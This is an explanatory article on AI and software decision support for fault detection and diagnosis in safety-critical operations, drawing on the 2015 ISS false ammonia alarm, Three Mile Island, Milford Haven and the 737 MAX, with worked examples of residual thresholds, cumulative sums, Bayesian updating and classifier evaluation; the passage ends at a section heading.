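# AI decision support for fault diagnosis and recovery in safety-critical operations

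## What operators face when something fails

Fault diagnosis and recovery means noticing that equipment has failed, finding out what failed, and returning the system to a safe state. Nuclear plant operators, airline pilots, grid dispatchers, chemical plant crews and spacecraft flight controllers all do this, mostly through instruments, because nobody can look inside a running reactor or a sealed cooling loop. They often have only minutes. A support tool is software that detects a problem, proposes a cause or recommends a response while a person still makes at least part of the decision. These tools range from hand-written rules to neural networks trained on simulated failures and, more recently, language models.

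### Basic terms

A *fault* is a defect or malfunction in equipment, a sensor or software that can lead to loss of function. Operators usually see an *anomaly*, an observed departure from expected behaviour, rather than the fault itself. The cause may be a fault, a sensor error or something harmless. If the level reading on a tank jumps, for example, the tank may be filling, the sensor may have failed, or a colleague may have opened a valve on purpose. *Detection* means establishing that something is abnormal. *Diagnosis* means establishing what caused the anomaly. *Recovery* covers the actions that return the system to a safe or normal state, including checking that they worked.

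Some hazards are too fast or too deadly for operators to wait for a diagnosis. Engineers handle these with *safing*, a pre-approved automatic action that puts equipment in a safe state before anyone knows the cause. How long people can investigate depends on the *time margin*, the time left before the system reaches a limit that causes harm or triggers an automatic shutdown.

Astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS) learn to work out one such margin by hand. Tobias and McMillan (2023), in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, describe how NASA crews respond when the cabin leaks air. Using a pressure gauge, a watch and printed charts, they calculate a "reserve time":

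T = (P / (dP/dt)) × ln(Pmin / P)

Here P is the current cabin pressure, dP/dt is the rate at which it is changing (negative during a leak), and Pmin is 490 mmHg, the pressure at which some key equipment stops working. A cabin at 760 mmHg that is losing 5 mmHg a minute has about 67 minutes. The crew look for the leak by closing hatches. Each volume they shut off from the leak leaves less air to feed it, so the pressure falls faster, leaving less time to search, and they have to recalculate. When ten minutes remain, they stop searching and retreat to a part of the station that holds pressure. On Orion, NASA's capsule for lunar missions, a pressure loss that would take six and a half hours on the station would take less than ten minutes, and NASA plans for the crew to put on their spacesuits without searching for the leak.

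*Situation awareness* is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Workload* is the mental effort a task demands, which researchers measure with questionnaires, a second task or physiological signs. An operator with a low workload can still be wrong about the state of the plant.

### Four stages of the operator's work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ATHEANA method (A Technique for Human Error Analysis) divides an operator's work in an abnormal situation into four stages. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a control-room display built around those stages and lists the errors operators can make in each.

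| Stage | What the operator does | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | Notices alarms and unusual readings | Misses a critical alarm among many; misjudges readings from a faulty sensor |
| Situation assessment | Works out what state the plant is in | Confuses the cause of the event |
| Response planning | Selects actions and procedures | Misjudges the time available and responds late |
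| Response implementation | Carries out the actions | Skips a step, operates the wrong control, acts late |

Diagnosis belongs to the first two stages. In a nuclear plant, operators use the diagnosis to choose an abnormal operating procedure, a written set of steps with its own entry conditions. A large reactor has many such procedures, and a late or wrong choice can turn a disturbance into an emergency. The missed alarm in the first row is a particular danger during an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short period than an operator can read and act on.

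Cho and Lee also use the decision ladder, a model by the human-factors researcher Jens Rasmussen of how operators get from an observation to an action under time pressure. After an alert, the operator observes the plant, identifies its state, predicts consequences, weighs the options, and only then picks a procedure and acts. Cho and Lee infer that a tool which outputs only a final answer does not help the operator with the middle steps, where the reasoning takes place. This is a design argument that they did not test with operators. In terms of the ladder, a memorised emergency drill takes people straight from the alert to the action, and someone else has to work through the steps in between.

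### The false ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

The space station cools itself with water, which picks up heat inside the modules, and ammonia, which circulates outside and carries that heat to the radiators. The two fluids pass close to each other in heat exchangers without mixing. If the barrier between them broke, high-pressure ammonia could burst into the water loop and then into the cabin. Even small amounts can kill, and the crew have no adequate way to remove ammonia from the air. Tobias and McMillan call such a leak the least likely of the emergencies NASA prepares for on the station and potentially the most severe. In 2012 NASA began a set of improvements, including automatic detection software and an emergency-level alarm.

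Detection relies on an accumulator, a small reservoir that takes up changes in the volume of water in the loop. If its level suddenly rises, something is getting into the loop, and the main concern is ammonia. *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the early hours of 14 January, the accumulator reading for one water loop in Node 2, a module in the US part of the station, instantly jumped by 15% to 55.62%. That was high enough to set off the alarm.

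NASA (2018), a book by its flight directors, gives the fullest account of what followed. A red toxic-atmosphere alert lit up the front wall of Mission Control in Houston. The thermal and life-support controller told the flight director that the crew should be starting their emergency response "while I confirm". Software on the station had already turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew went to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and shut the hatch behind them. All of this happened before anyone had a diagnosis. Crews train to assume that any unexplained toxic-atmosphere alarm means ammonia.

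The ground team had to assess the situation, and the early evidence conflicted. Pressure in the water loop began to rise, which fitted a leak, so controllers started the leak procedure by stopping the external ammonia pump, closing off the main ammonia tank and lowering the pressure in the external loop. But two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards had failed their self-tests in a Node 2 multiplexer/demultiplexer, a computer that relays sensor readings and commands, according to NASA notes quoted in NASASpaceflight's *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (2015). Without those cards, the team could no longer see the accumulator level.

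The crew measured the air in the Russian segment and found no ammonia. Controllers in Houston looked for the other signs that a real leak should have produced and did not find them. Seven months later, Ungar and colleagues explained why the reading was physically implausible. An instantaneous jump in the accumulator would mean a large leak. Because the ammonia is at much higher pressure than the water, a large leak would have pushed the accumulator to the end of its travel, but the reading stopped just past half. The loop pressure should also have jumped at the same moment, since the two always move together in this type of accumulator, but it did not.

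Controllers turned the data unit off and on again, and the reading returned to normal. In a statement quoted by Universe Today, a space news site, NASA said it suspected a transient error in the unit. NASA did not rely on the normal reading, which was weak evidence about the air in the module because the unit had just malfunctioned. The crew went back in wearing masks, tested the atmosphere and found no ammonia. NASA's accounts give different times for the alarm and the crew's return. The book puts the alarm at 2:49 a.m. Houston time and the return nine hours later, while NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for that day puts them at 3:58 a.m. and about 2:06 p.m., roughly ten hours apart.

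Recovery took far longer than diagnosis. The leak procedure had left an 18-litre bubble of vapour in the external ammonia loop, and some of the liquid in the idle pipes had cooled to about −30 °C. Pushing that liquid back in carelessly could have frozen the water in the heat exchangers. Engineers checked the risk with a computer model and with hand calculations. The two methods gave quite different temperatures, but the engineers went ahead because even the more pessimistic result stayed above freezing. They then fed in 2.8 litres at a time, four hours apart. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* for 16 January records that half the power loads in Node 2 and in the Japanese and European laboratories were still off two days after the alarm. The loop was ready to restart only after four days. The safing was right, given what a real leak would have done, but a designer who makes a safing action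 easier to trigger should take into account the lost power and long recovery that can follow.

### Three Mile Island and the valve light

Unlike the people in the 2015 case, who rightly doubted an instrument, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania believed a misleading one on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. The utility had installed an indicator light for this valve after it stuck open in an earlier incident, but the President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

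The operators thought the valve was shut, so they did not recognise that they were losing coolant. Their next steps were reasonable given that belief. Water seemed about to overfill the pressurizer, the tank that controls system pressure, so they cut back the emergency cooling flow. The core overheated and partly melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* adds that the reactor vessel had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. The operators therefore lacked the kind of cross-check that Houston had in 2015. The Commission also blamed poor training. The light matters to anyone designing a support tool, because software that treated the same signal as showing the valve's position would have started from the same false assumption.

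### Where a tool could help, and the hard case

The case for a support tool is that computers do some things better than tired people, most obviously working quickly. The station's computers calculate reserve time, but crews still practise the manual method because a computer may be out of reach in an emergency.

Memory also limits operators during a failure. When fire broke out behind a panel, space station crews once had to search pages of reference tables to find where to sample the air, and the correct locations changed as NASA rewired the station. A simple app replaced the tables around 2013. Tobias and McMillan describe it as much quicker and less confusing, but they give no measurements, and this is NASA's view of its own tool. The app did not use AI, which suggests that a good lookup table could do some jobs for which people might propose a neural network.

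Operators must also follow many signals at once. A flight controller typically listens to more than a dozen voice channels while watching the data. Cho and Lee raise a similar concern about nuclear control rooms, where operators get alarms and raw readings and must work out for themselves what is happening. In 2015, a program that compared the ammonia alarm with the card failures two seconds later could have immediately identified a data fault as a possible cause, but it could not have confirmed that the module was safe for the crew.

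Unexpected faults are harder for everyone. According to NASA, real failures in space are "more often than not" ones that nobody anticipated or fully understood at first. Before 2015, its engineers had not considered the failure that triggered the ammonia alarm credible. Procedures, drills and alarm logic are all based on failures that somebody thought of beforehand, so an operator facing any other failure has to reason from how the system works.

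NASA controllers had handled a data-unit failure badly in a simulation on 24 April 2013. A unit in the US laboratory stopped communicating with the rest of the station, which cut off the accumulator readings. The flight control team did not grasp what else they had lost. The chief instructor noticed and added a simulated ammonia leak to the exercise. No automatic alarm sounded, because the data that would have triggered it could not get through, so the simulated crew smelled the gas and pressed the alarm button themselves. Controllers then wasted time trying to separate two cooling loops through valves that depended on the same broken unit, and the crew stopped answering calls. In the real event in 2015, another faulty data unit indicated a leak that did not exist. NASA credits repeated drills for the better outcome, which is plausible, but the absence of ammonia also made the real event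 less dangerous.

Support tools can also struggle with a *novel fault*, one absent from their rules, models or training data. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably outside their training data, perform poorly when instruments are faulty, and lose accuracy when engineers train them on a simulator and then connect them to a real plant. The 2015 alarm combined an unforeseen cause with a false reading. A classifier trained only on simulated cooling faults, with no category for a broken data unit, could well have labelled it an ammonia leak with high confidence. An operator prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or its silence without making the checks that would expose an error, might have accepted that diagnosis.

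Evidence from outside the faulty unit, above all a measurement of the air, settled the matter in 2015. Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, adapt the event to a crew on the way to Mars, where a message to Earth can take up to 22 minutes each way. In their design, software proposes observations that could distinguish a real leak from an instrument error, and a free-flying robot already inside the closed module makes them. The module stays isolated until the crew approve a change. They ran the sequence on a prototype with a simulated ammonia reading, and they claim only that the parts work together, with no evidence yet of better diagnoses. Their distinction between gathering information and changing the system is useful well beyond spacecraft, because an operator short of time must constantly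 choose between the two.

To help with such choices, a tool has to detect faults, find their causes, present a diagnosis that people can judge, support the recovery, and fit a clear division of authority. Its makers and buyers then have to test it with real operators and get it approved for use.

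## Detecting a fault without flooding the operator

The simplest detector is an alarm that sounds when a pressure, temperature or level crosses a fixed limit. Operators can understand such an alarm at once, but the same limit has to serve every operating condition, and one wide enough for start-up without false alarms may let a fault at steady power grow for a long time. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, the level controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The low-level alarm stays silent until the valve is fully open and can no longer make up for the leak.

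### Residuals and thresholds

A more sensitive detector compares each reading with the value it should have at that moment. The difference is the *residual*:

residual = measured value − predicted value

The prediction can come from physical equations or from past data. For the leaking tank, software could predict the inlet valve's position from the outflow. The valve would soon be further open than predicted, while the level still looked normal.

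Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so engineers have to decide how large a residual should trigger an alarm. The table shows an illustrative case in which a sensor gives one reading a second, its noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent between readings, and a fault shifts the residual by 4σ.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per day | Chance of catching the fault at each reading | Average wait for the alarm |
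|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | about 230 | 84% | 1.2 seconds |
| 4σ | about 5 | 50% | 2 seconds |
| 5σ | one every 20 days | 16% | 6 seconds |

Even at 5σ, a plant with 1,000 such sensors would have about 50 false alarms a day. Whether the extra few seconds matter depends on how much time there is to respond. They are harmless for a tank that takes an hour to empty but could be serious for an aircraft close to the ground.

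Small faults are harder, and for those it helps to add up evidence over several readings. The *cumulative sum* method keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + residual − k)

Subtracting the allowance k at each reading keeps the running total near zero while the residuals are only noise, but a persistent shift makes the total climb until it reaches an alarm level. With common settings (k = 0.5σ and an alarm at 5σ), this method detects a shift of 1σ after about 10 readings on average, compared with about 44 for a plain 3σ threshold with a similar false-alarm rate. The running total is slightly slower to detect large, sudden faults, so engineers often use it together with a threshold.

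### Learned models of normal behaviour

Many plants have no equations accurate enough to predict every reading. Engineers can instead train a model, such as an *autoencoder*, on records of normal operation. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the originals. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of readings much less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the residual. Training needs no examples of faults, which is an advantage where serious faults are rare, and the method can in principle detect new kinds of fault.

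The model will also flag anything else that differs from the training data, including a harmless new operating mode. If the records contain a fault that nobody noticed, the model learns it as normal. Regular retraining can also make it treat a slow drift as normal. Because the model predicts each reading partly from the others, one bad sensor can distort the predictions for working sensors and lead the operator to check the wrong instrument.

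Another approach is to ask how well the readings fit together. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2023), a preprint about a simulated formaldehyde plant, describes a tool built on a probabilistic model of how the plant's variables affect one another. The tool computes a measure of conflict between readings e₁ to eₙ:

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

The top line is the probability of seeing the readings together if they were unrelated, and the bottom line is the probability the model gives to the actual combination. A positive result means the readings fit together worse than unrelated readings would. Suppose high pump power and low tank pressure each have a probability of 0.1, but the model gives the pair a probability of only 0.001. The ratio is 0.01/0.001 = 10, so the conflict is positive. The tool then adds each possible fault to the calculation. If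 a failed nitrogen valve has a probability of 0.005, and the valve failure and both readings together have a probability of 0.0008, the ratio falls to about 0.06. The conflict turns negative, and the tool reports the valve failure as an explanation. It can only report faults that its designers included, although a conflict that none of them explains would still be a useful warning.

### Bad sensor or bad process

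Before anyone acts on an anomaly, they need to know whether the plant has changed or only the sensor reading has. Two sensors measuring the same quantity can reveal a disagreement but not which one is at fault. A third allows a majority vote, but ice or a shared calibration error can make the majority wrong.

When two sensors disagree, physical relationships between different measurements help identify the faulty one. For example, a tank might have two level sensors, A and B, and flow meters on its inlet and outlet. The volume in the tank should change by the inflow minus the outflow, so software can check that balance separately with each level sensor's readings.

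| Cause | A and B agree | Balance holds with A | Balance holds with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A drifts | No | No | Yes |
| Tank leaks | Yes | No | No |
| A flow meter drifts | Yes | No | No |

A drifting level sensor is easy to identify from these four instruments, but a leak and a bad flow meter produce the same pattern, so further analysis of the same readings can't distinguish them. Someone has to add a measurement or inspect the tank. Comparing accumulator level with loop pressure after the false ammonia alarm of 2015 was one such check.

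### Why a good detector can still be mostly wrong

Serious faults are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical system, a fault is present in 1 check in 1,000. The detector catches 99% of faults (its *sensitivity*) and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 checks, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

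Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of alarms that are real to about 50%. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would hardly change that share. A buyer therefore needs to know the detector's false-alarm rate in normal service and the expected frequency of the fault, because a figure such as "99% accurate" leaves out both.

Requiring two such detectors to agree can reduce false alarms further. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in only 1 healthy check in 10,000, and about 91% of the joint alarms are real, but the pair misses about 2% of faults instead of 1%. Independence is hard to achieve because two algorithms that read the same faulty sensor will tend to go wrong together. If the second detector also raises a false alarm half the times the first one does, the share of real alarms drops to about 16%.

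### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Human-factors researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on with other work when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had students track a moving target while an imperfect aid monitored a system for failures. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, not just compliance as one might expect, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. Misses mainly reduced reliance. The students watched the gauges more closely themselves, and their tracking got somewhat worse.

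Professionals at work do not always react that way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined records of collision alerts at five US air traffic control centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no less ready to respond. Controllers watch the traffic on radar anyway and often act before the alert. Operators who cannot check an alarm as easily may behave more like the students, so a false alarm probably does less harm when the evidence behind it is quick to inspect.

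### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

In a real upset, one fault disturbs many variables, and each can cross its own limit and set off an alarm. This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed several units in the morning, and operators struggled for about five hours to steady the plant before escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave it. Comparing the vessel's inflow and outflow would have exposed the problem, but the control-panel graphics gave no overview of the process. HSE also found that excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that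 staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The count usually quoted from the official investigation is 275 alarms for two operators in the last eleven minutes, or about one every two and a half seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that pace, and the few that mattered looked much like the rest.

The process industries now have benchmarks for alarm rates. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm-management standard (2016 edition), an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each faced about 125 in ten minutes. A plant can meet the benchmarks for average rates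 over a quiet month and still overwhelm its operators on the day of an emergency.

### Reducing the flood

The first remedy, *rationalisation*, needs no AI. For every alarm, a team records what could go wrong, what the operator should do about it and how long that would take. If an alarm requires no action, the team removes it or turns it into a log entry. The team then prioritises the remaining alarms by the severity of the consequence and the time available. The standard suggests making only about 5% of alarms high priority, since a priority that most alarms share is useless for sorting them. Short delays and separate on and off limits stop an alarm from sounding repeatedly while a reading hovers around its threshold.

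Software can also suppress alarms that follow predictably from one event. When a pump stops, low flow and low pressure downstream are expected, so the operator needs only the pump alarm. But a pipe that broke at the same moment might also cause low pressure, and suppressing that alarm could hide the break. A safer design keeps the suppressed alarms one click away and restores them if the readings differ from what a stopped pump would cause.

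Grouping collects alarms under a likely common cause. This can reduce forty alarms to three or four items, but it is already a form of diagnosis, and a wrong grouping can hide the alarm that would have revealed the mistake.

The experimental evidence for these remedies is thinner than their wide use suggests. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that participants with prioritised alarms made fewer errors during a simulated alarm flood than those without (p = 0.034). But this was one of about thirty comparisons between the two groups, so at least one such result could easily arise by chance. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students.

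### Predicting who will need help

In the same study, Amazu and colleagues also wanted to predict whether an operator would handle an alarm correctly, using a plant's ordinary logs rather than eye trackers or electrodes. They had 92 people run the formaldehyde simulator through three failures of increasing difficulty, with four levels of support, and analysed the data from 87 of them. They extracted measures from the logs such as the number of alarms, the number acknowledged, the number of plant displays opened and the participant's response time.

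The best model, a simple Bayesian network, classified 89.5% of outcomes correctly. The number of alarms was the most informative measure, followed by the scenario. Reaction time, the delay before the participant first switched the affected control to manual, had no predictive value.

The headline figure is less impressive than it looks. About 72% of the test cases ended without an error, so a model that always predicted success would have scored 72%. A guess based only on the scenario would have scored about 82%, according to a rough calculation from the model's own success estimates, because nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario and most people failed in the hardest. That guess would not be possible in a real control room, where nobody knows in advance which scenario is under way. The model also missed about 5 of every 23 errors.

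Another problem is that the researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario. An operator who is losing control of a plant will get more alarms, so a high count may be a result of the failure rather than an early sign of it. To show that the method could trigger help in time, they would have to predict the outcome from the first minute or two alone. When they added questionnaire answers, participants' ratings of their own situation awareness became a strong predictor and the alarm count dropped out of the model, but giving operators a questionnaire during an upset is impractical.

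### Several alerts from one sensor: the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty sensor set off several warnings at once. The sensor measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to activate MCAS, a system that pushed the nose down when this angle became too high.

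The fullest account of the alerting problem is *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right on the Indonesian flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian flight. The false reading activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS also began to push the nose down, more than 20 times in six minutes on the Indonesian flight.

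A different crew had flown the same Indonesian aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabilizer (the movable tail surface that MCAS was driving). They switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a third warning light to an engineer, but none of the three identified the failed sensor.

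Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure. It tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the stick shaker and disagreement alerts that accompanied it in the real flights. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. Testing any support tool with only the symptom its designers have in mind will likewise make the operator's task look easier than it is.

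The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some would require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure can produce and to check their assumptions about pilots with proper methods. In the last two, the NTSB asked the FAA to write design standards for diagnostic tools that rank and clarify failure indications, and then to require these tools on transport aircraft. FAA researchers had already written in 1996 that secondary warnings could hide the primary failure and that crews needed better diagnostic tools.

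In a 2020 certification law, Congress set a deadline for modern crew alerting on new aircraft. Up in the Sky's *Geen nieuw waarschuwingssyteem voor Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2022) reports that in May 2022 Boeing said it would not fit a new alerting system to the MAX 10, its largest 737, and disputed that evidence showed a safety benefit. Fitting one would have meant redesigning much of the cockpit. According to CAPA's *FAA to review Boeing's proposed 737 MAX 10 enhanced flight crew alerting* (2025), Congress reportedly planned to lift the deadline and require a retrofit of existing MAX aircraft, at Boeing's expense, within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

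The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. It was the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law. These include additional documentation of safety assessments and evaluation of human factors, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly certificated 737s must have the improved protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029.

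The required changes include a system to deal with erroneous angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. CAPA calls the system "synthetic", which means that software estimates the angle from other measurements so the aircraft can check its sensors against the estimate. That should prevent many false alerts, and being able to silence a warning should help when a false one still occurs. Neither change ranks the remaining alerts, so a crew facing several would still have to work out which to deal with first.

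## Finding the cause and testing the method that finds it

An alarm shows that something is wrong but rarely why. Finding the cause is hard because different faults can produce the same readings, and one fault can look different at full power and at half power.

In the 1980s, engineers tried to capture specialists' knowledge in *expert systems*, programs made of if-then rules such as "if reactor pressure is falling and radiation in the containment building is rising, conclude that coolant is leaking." These programs did well on the cases their rules covered but were prone to fail on others. One failed radiation monitor could stop the right rule from applying. Two simultaneous faults needed their own rule, and adding a new pump or valve meant rechecking many old rules. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* points out that rules are also difficult to apply when the situation is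 uncertain.

Most later tools rely instead on a model of how the plant works, a network of probabilities, or a classifier trained on examples of faults.

### Reasoning from a model of the plant

The simplest model-based tool is a *fault-signature table*, like the earlier one for a tank with two level sensors. Engineers choose a set of checks and work out which ones each fault would cause to fail. Software then looks for the fault whose pattern matches the checks that are failing now. Two faults can share a pattern, and a small fault that should cause two checks to fail may cause only one to fail, making it look like a different fault.

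In *consistency-based diagnosis*, the software predicts what the readings would be if every component worked, then looks for actual readings that contradict the prediction. It does not need a list of fault patterns. Suppose a pump feeds two pipes, each with an open valve and a flow meter. If meter 1 reads zero and meter 2 reads normal, the reading from meter 1 contradicts the prediction.

1. If the pump, valve 1 and meter 1 all worked, meter 1 would show a flow. At least one of them has failed.
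2. If the pump had stopped, nothing would flow through meter 2 either. The pump can be the culprit only if meter 2 is also wrong.
3. That leaves three explanations: valve 1 is shut, meter 1 has failed, or the pump has stopped and meter 2 has failed.
4. If each component fails independently in 1 case in 1,000, either single fault is about 1,000 times as likely as the double fault, so the software ranks the double fault last.

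This method treats sensors as parts that can fail, and it can find combinations of faults that nobody listed. It can also locate a component that is failing in an unforeseen way, because it needs only a description of how the component normally behaves. Its ranking of possible causes is less reliable because it assumes that failures are independent. Two meters wired to the same data unit can fail together, but software whose model omits the data unit would rate that as unlikely.

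NASA used consistency-based diagnosis in Livingstone, a program that ran on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. Its model listed the modes each component could be in, such as open, closed or stuck shut, and what each mode implied for the sensor readings. Livingstone searched for the most probable combination of modes that fitted both the commands and the readings. NASA tested it in flight with simulated failures, including a stuck thruster valve and a sensor giving false readings, and the software handled them correctly. But engineers had picked those failures in advance, so the test showed that the method could run on a spacecraft without showing that it could diagnose unexpected failures. The model also used categories such as "low" and "normal" instead of numbers, which makes a gradual loss of performance hard to detect.

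PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, diagnoses faults numerically by applying the conservation of mass and energy to a plant's pumps, pipes and heat exchangers. Each balance gives a residual, the amount by which the measurements fail to balance. The program then looks for equipment or sensor faults that would explain which residuals have changed. It needs no examples of past failures, but it does need enough sensors to calculate the balances. If a heat exchanger has no outlet temperature sensor, for instance, the program can't calculate the heat balance, and it can't tell several faults apart.

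Both programs depend on an accurate model that someone keeps up to date. If a maintenance crew installs a bypass pipe and nobody adds it to the model, normal flow through the bypass will look like a leak.

### Bayesian networks and the ammonia alarm

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which causes and readings are nodes, and arrows show which of them influence which. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. When a reading arrives, the software updates the probability of each possible cause with Bayes' rule:

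P(cause | reading) = P(reading | cause) × P(cause) / P(reading)

The space station's 2015 ammonia alarm can serve as an example. All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose the crew test the air after the alarm and the meter shows no ammonia.

| Cause | Probability before the test | Chance of a "no ammonia" reading | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia leak | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
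| Instrument error | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.82 |
| Other thermal fault | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.695, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

The figure of 0.10 means the test would miss one real leak in ten, but the miss rate depends on where the crew take the sample. In 2015 they first measured the air in the Russian segment, behind a closed hatch, where it could have been clean even with ammonia in the adjoining segment. If the chance of a "no ammonia" reading there during a leak were 0.90, the test would lower the probability of a leak only from 0.30 to 0.29. A network that used 0.10 for both places would underestimate the probability of a leak after a clean reading behind the hatch. Even 0.04 is a high probability for something that could kill the crew, so a tool should keep showing a dangerous cause after it stops being the most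 likely one.

The probabilities are hard to get. Maintenance records cover common faults, but for rare ones engineers must rely on judgement. The probability tables also grow quickly. A reading with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities unless engineers assume that the causes act separately. These difficulties may be one reason why *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, which recommends Bayesian networks for decisions under uncertainty, found few reported uses of them in industry.

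Bayesian networks commonly fail in two ways. If the software counts two readings from the same broken unit as separate evidence, its probabilities become far too extreme. And because the probabilities always add up to 1, the probability of any cause missing from the network is divided among the listed causes. Instrument error reached 0.82 in the example partly because only three causes were listed. The conflict measure described earlier, which flags readings that fit together badly, can give some warning of a missing cause.

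### Choosing the next observation

The air test made a leak less likely, but it did not help distinguish between the other two causes. Instrument error was six times as likely as another thermal fault before the test and still is, because both would give a "no ammonia" reading equally often. A useful next check would give different results for the remaining causes.

One candidate is to check whether the pressure in the water loop jumped along with the accumulator level, as it should after any real change in the loop. Suppose the chance that pressure stayed steady when the level jumped is 0.05 for a leak, 0.95 for an instrument error and 0.10 for another thermal fault (also invented). Software can compare this check with a second air test by using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

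entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one cause is certain and 1.58 bits when three causes are equally likely. After the first air test, it is 0.82 bits. For each possible check, the software calculates the entropy that each result would leave, averages those values, weighted by how likely each result is, and subtracts the average from 0.82. It can do the same for the narrower question of whether there is a leak.

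| Next check | Expected drop in uncertainty about the cause | Expected drop in uncertainty about whether there is a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Second air test | 0.13 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Compare pressure with level | 0.42 bits | 0.09 bits |

The pressure comparison is three times as informative about the cause, but the second air test is better if the crew only need to know whether ammonia is leaking. A tool that recommends checks therefore has to account for the decision people are about to make. It should also account for how long each check takes and whether it puts anyone at risk. Comparing two stored readings takes seconds, whereas sampling the air inside a suspect module means sending in a person or a robot.

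The calculation also assumes that the second air test is independent of the first. If the crew use the same meter and the meter is broken, the second result adds no information.

### Classifiers trained on simulated faults

Serious faults are too rare to provide many real examples, so developers usually simulate them. They cut each simulated run into short stretches of readings, called windows, label each window with its fault, and train a neural network to predict the label. In operation, the network gives every fault on its list a score, s, and converts the scores into probabilities:

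P(fault c) = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s)

A trained classifier returns a diagnosis in a fraction of a second and can use patterns that no engineer has described, across dozens of sensors. But it needs many labelled examples and has no built-in knowledge of how the plant works.

Many researchers test their classifiers on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes the classic version, which has 21 faults and 52 variables, recorded every three minutes. In the test runs, each fault starts after eight simulated hours. The classifier in *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* (2026) identified the correct condition 93.6% of the time on this process.

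Results for simulated reactors can look even better. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, trained nine small networks on accidents from a Korean simulator of a 900-megawatt reactor. Each accident was a loss of coolant, a broken steam line, or a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where reactor coolant heats the water that drives the turbine. Each network learned two of these three types and classified them with 100% accuracy.

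### What a high score leaves out

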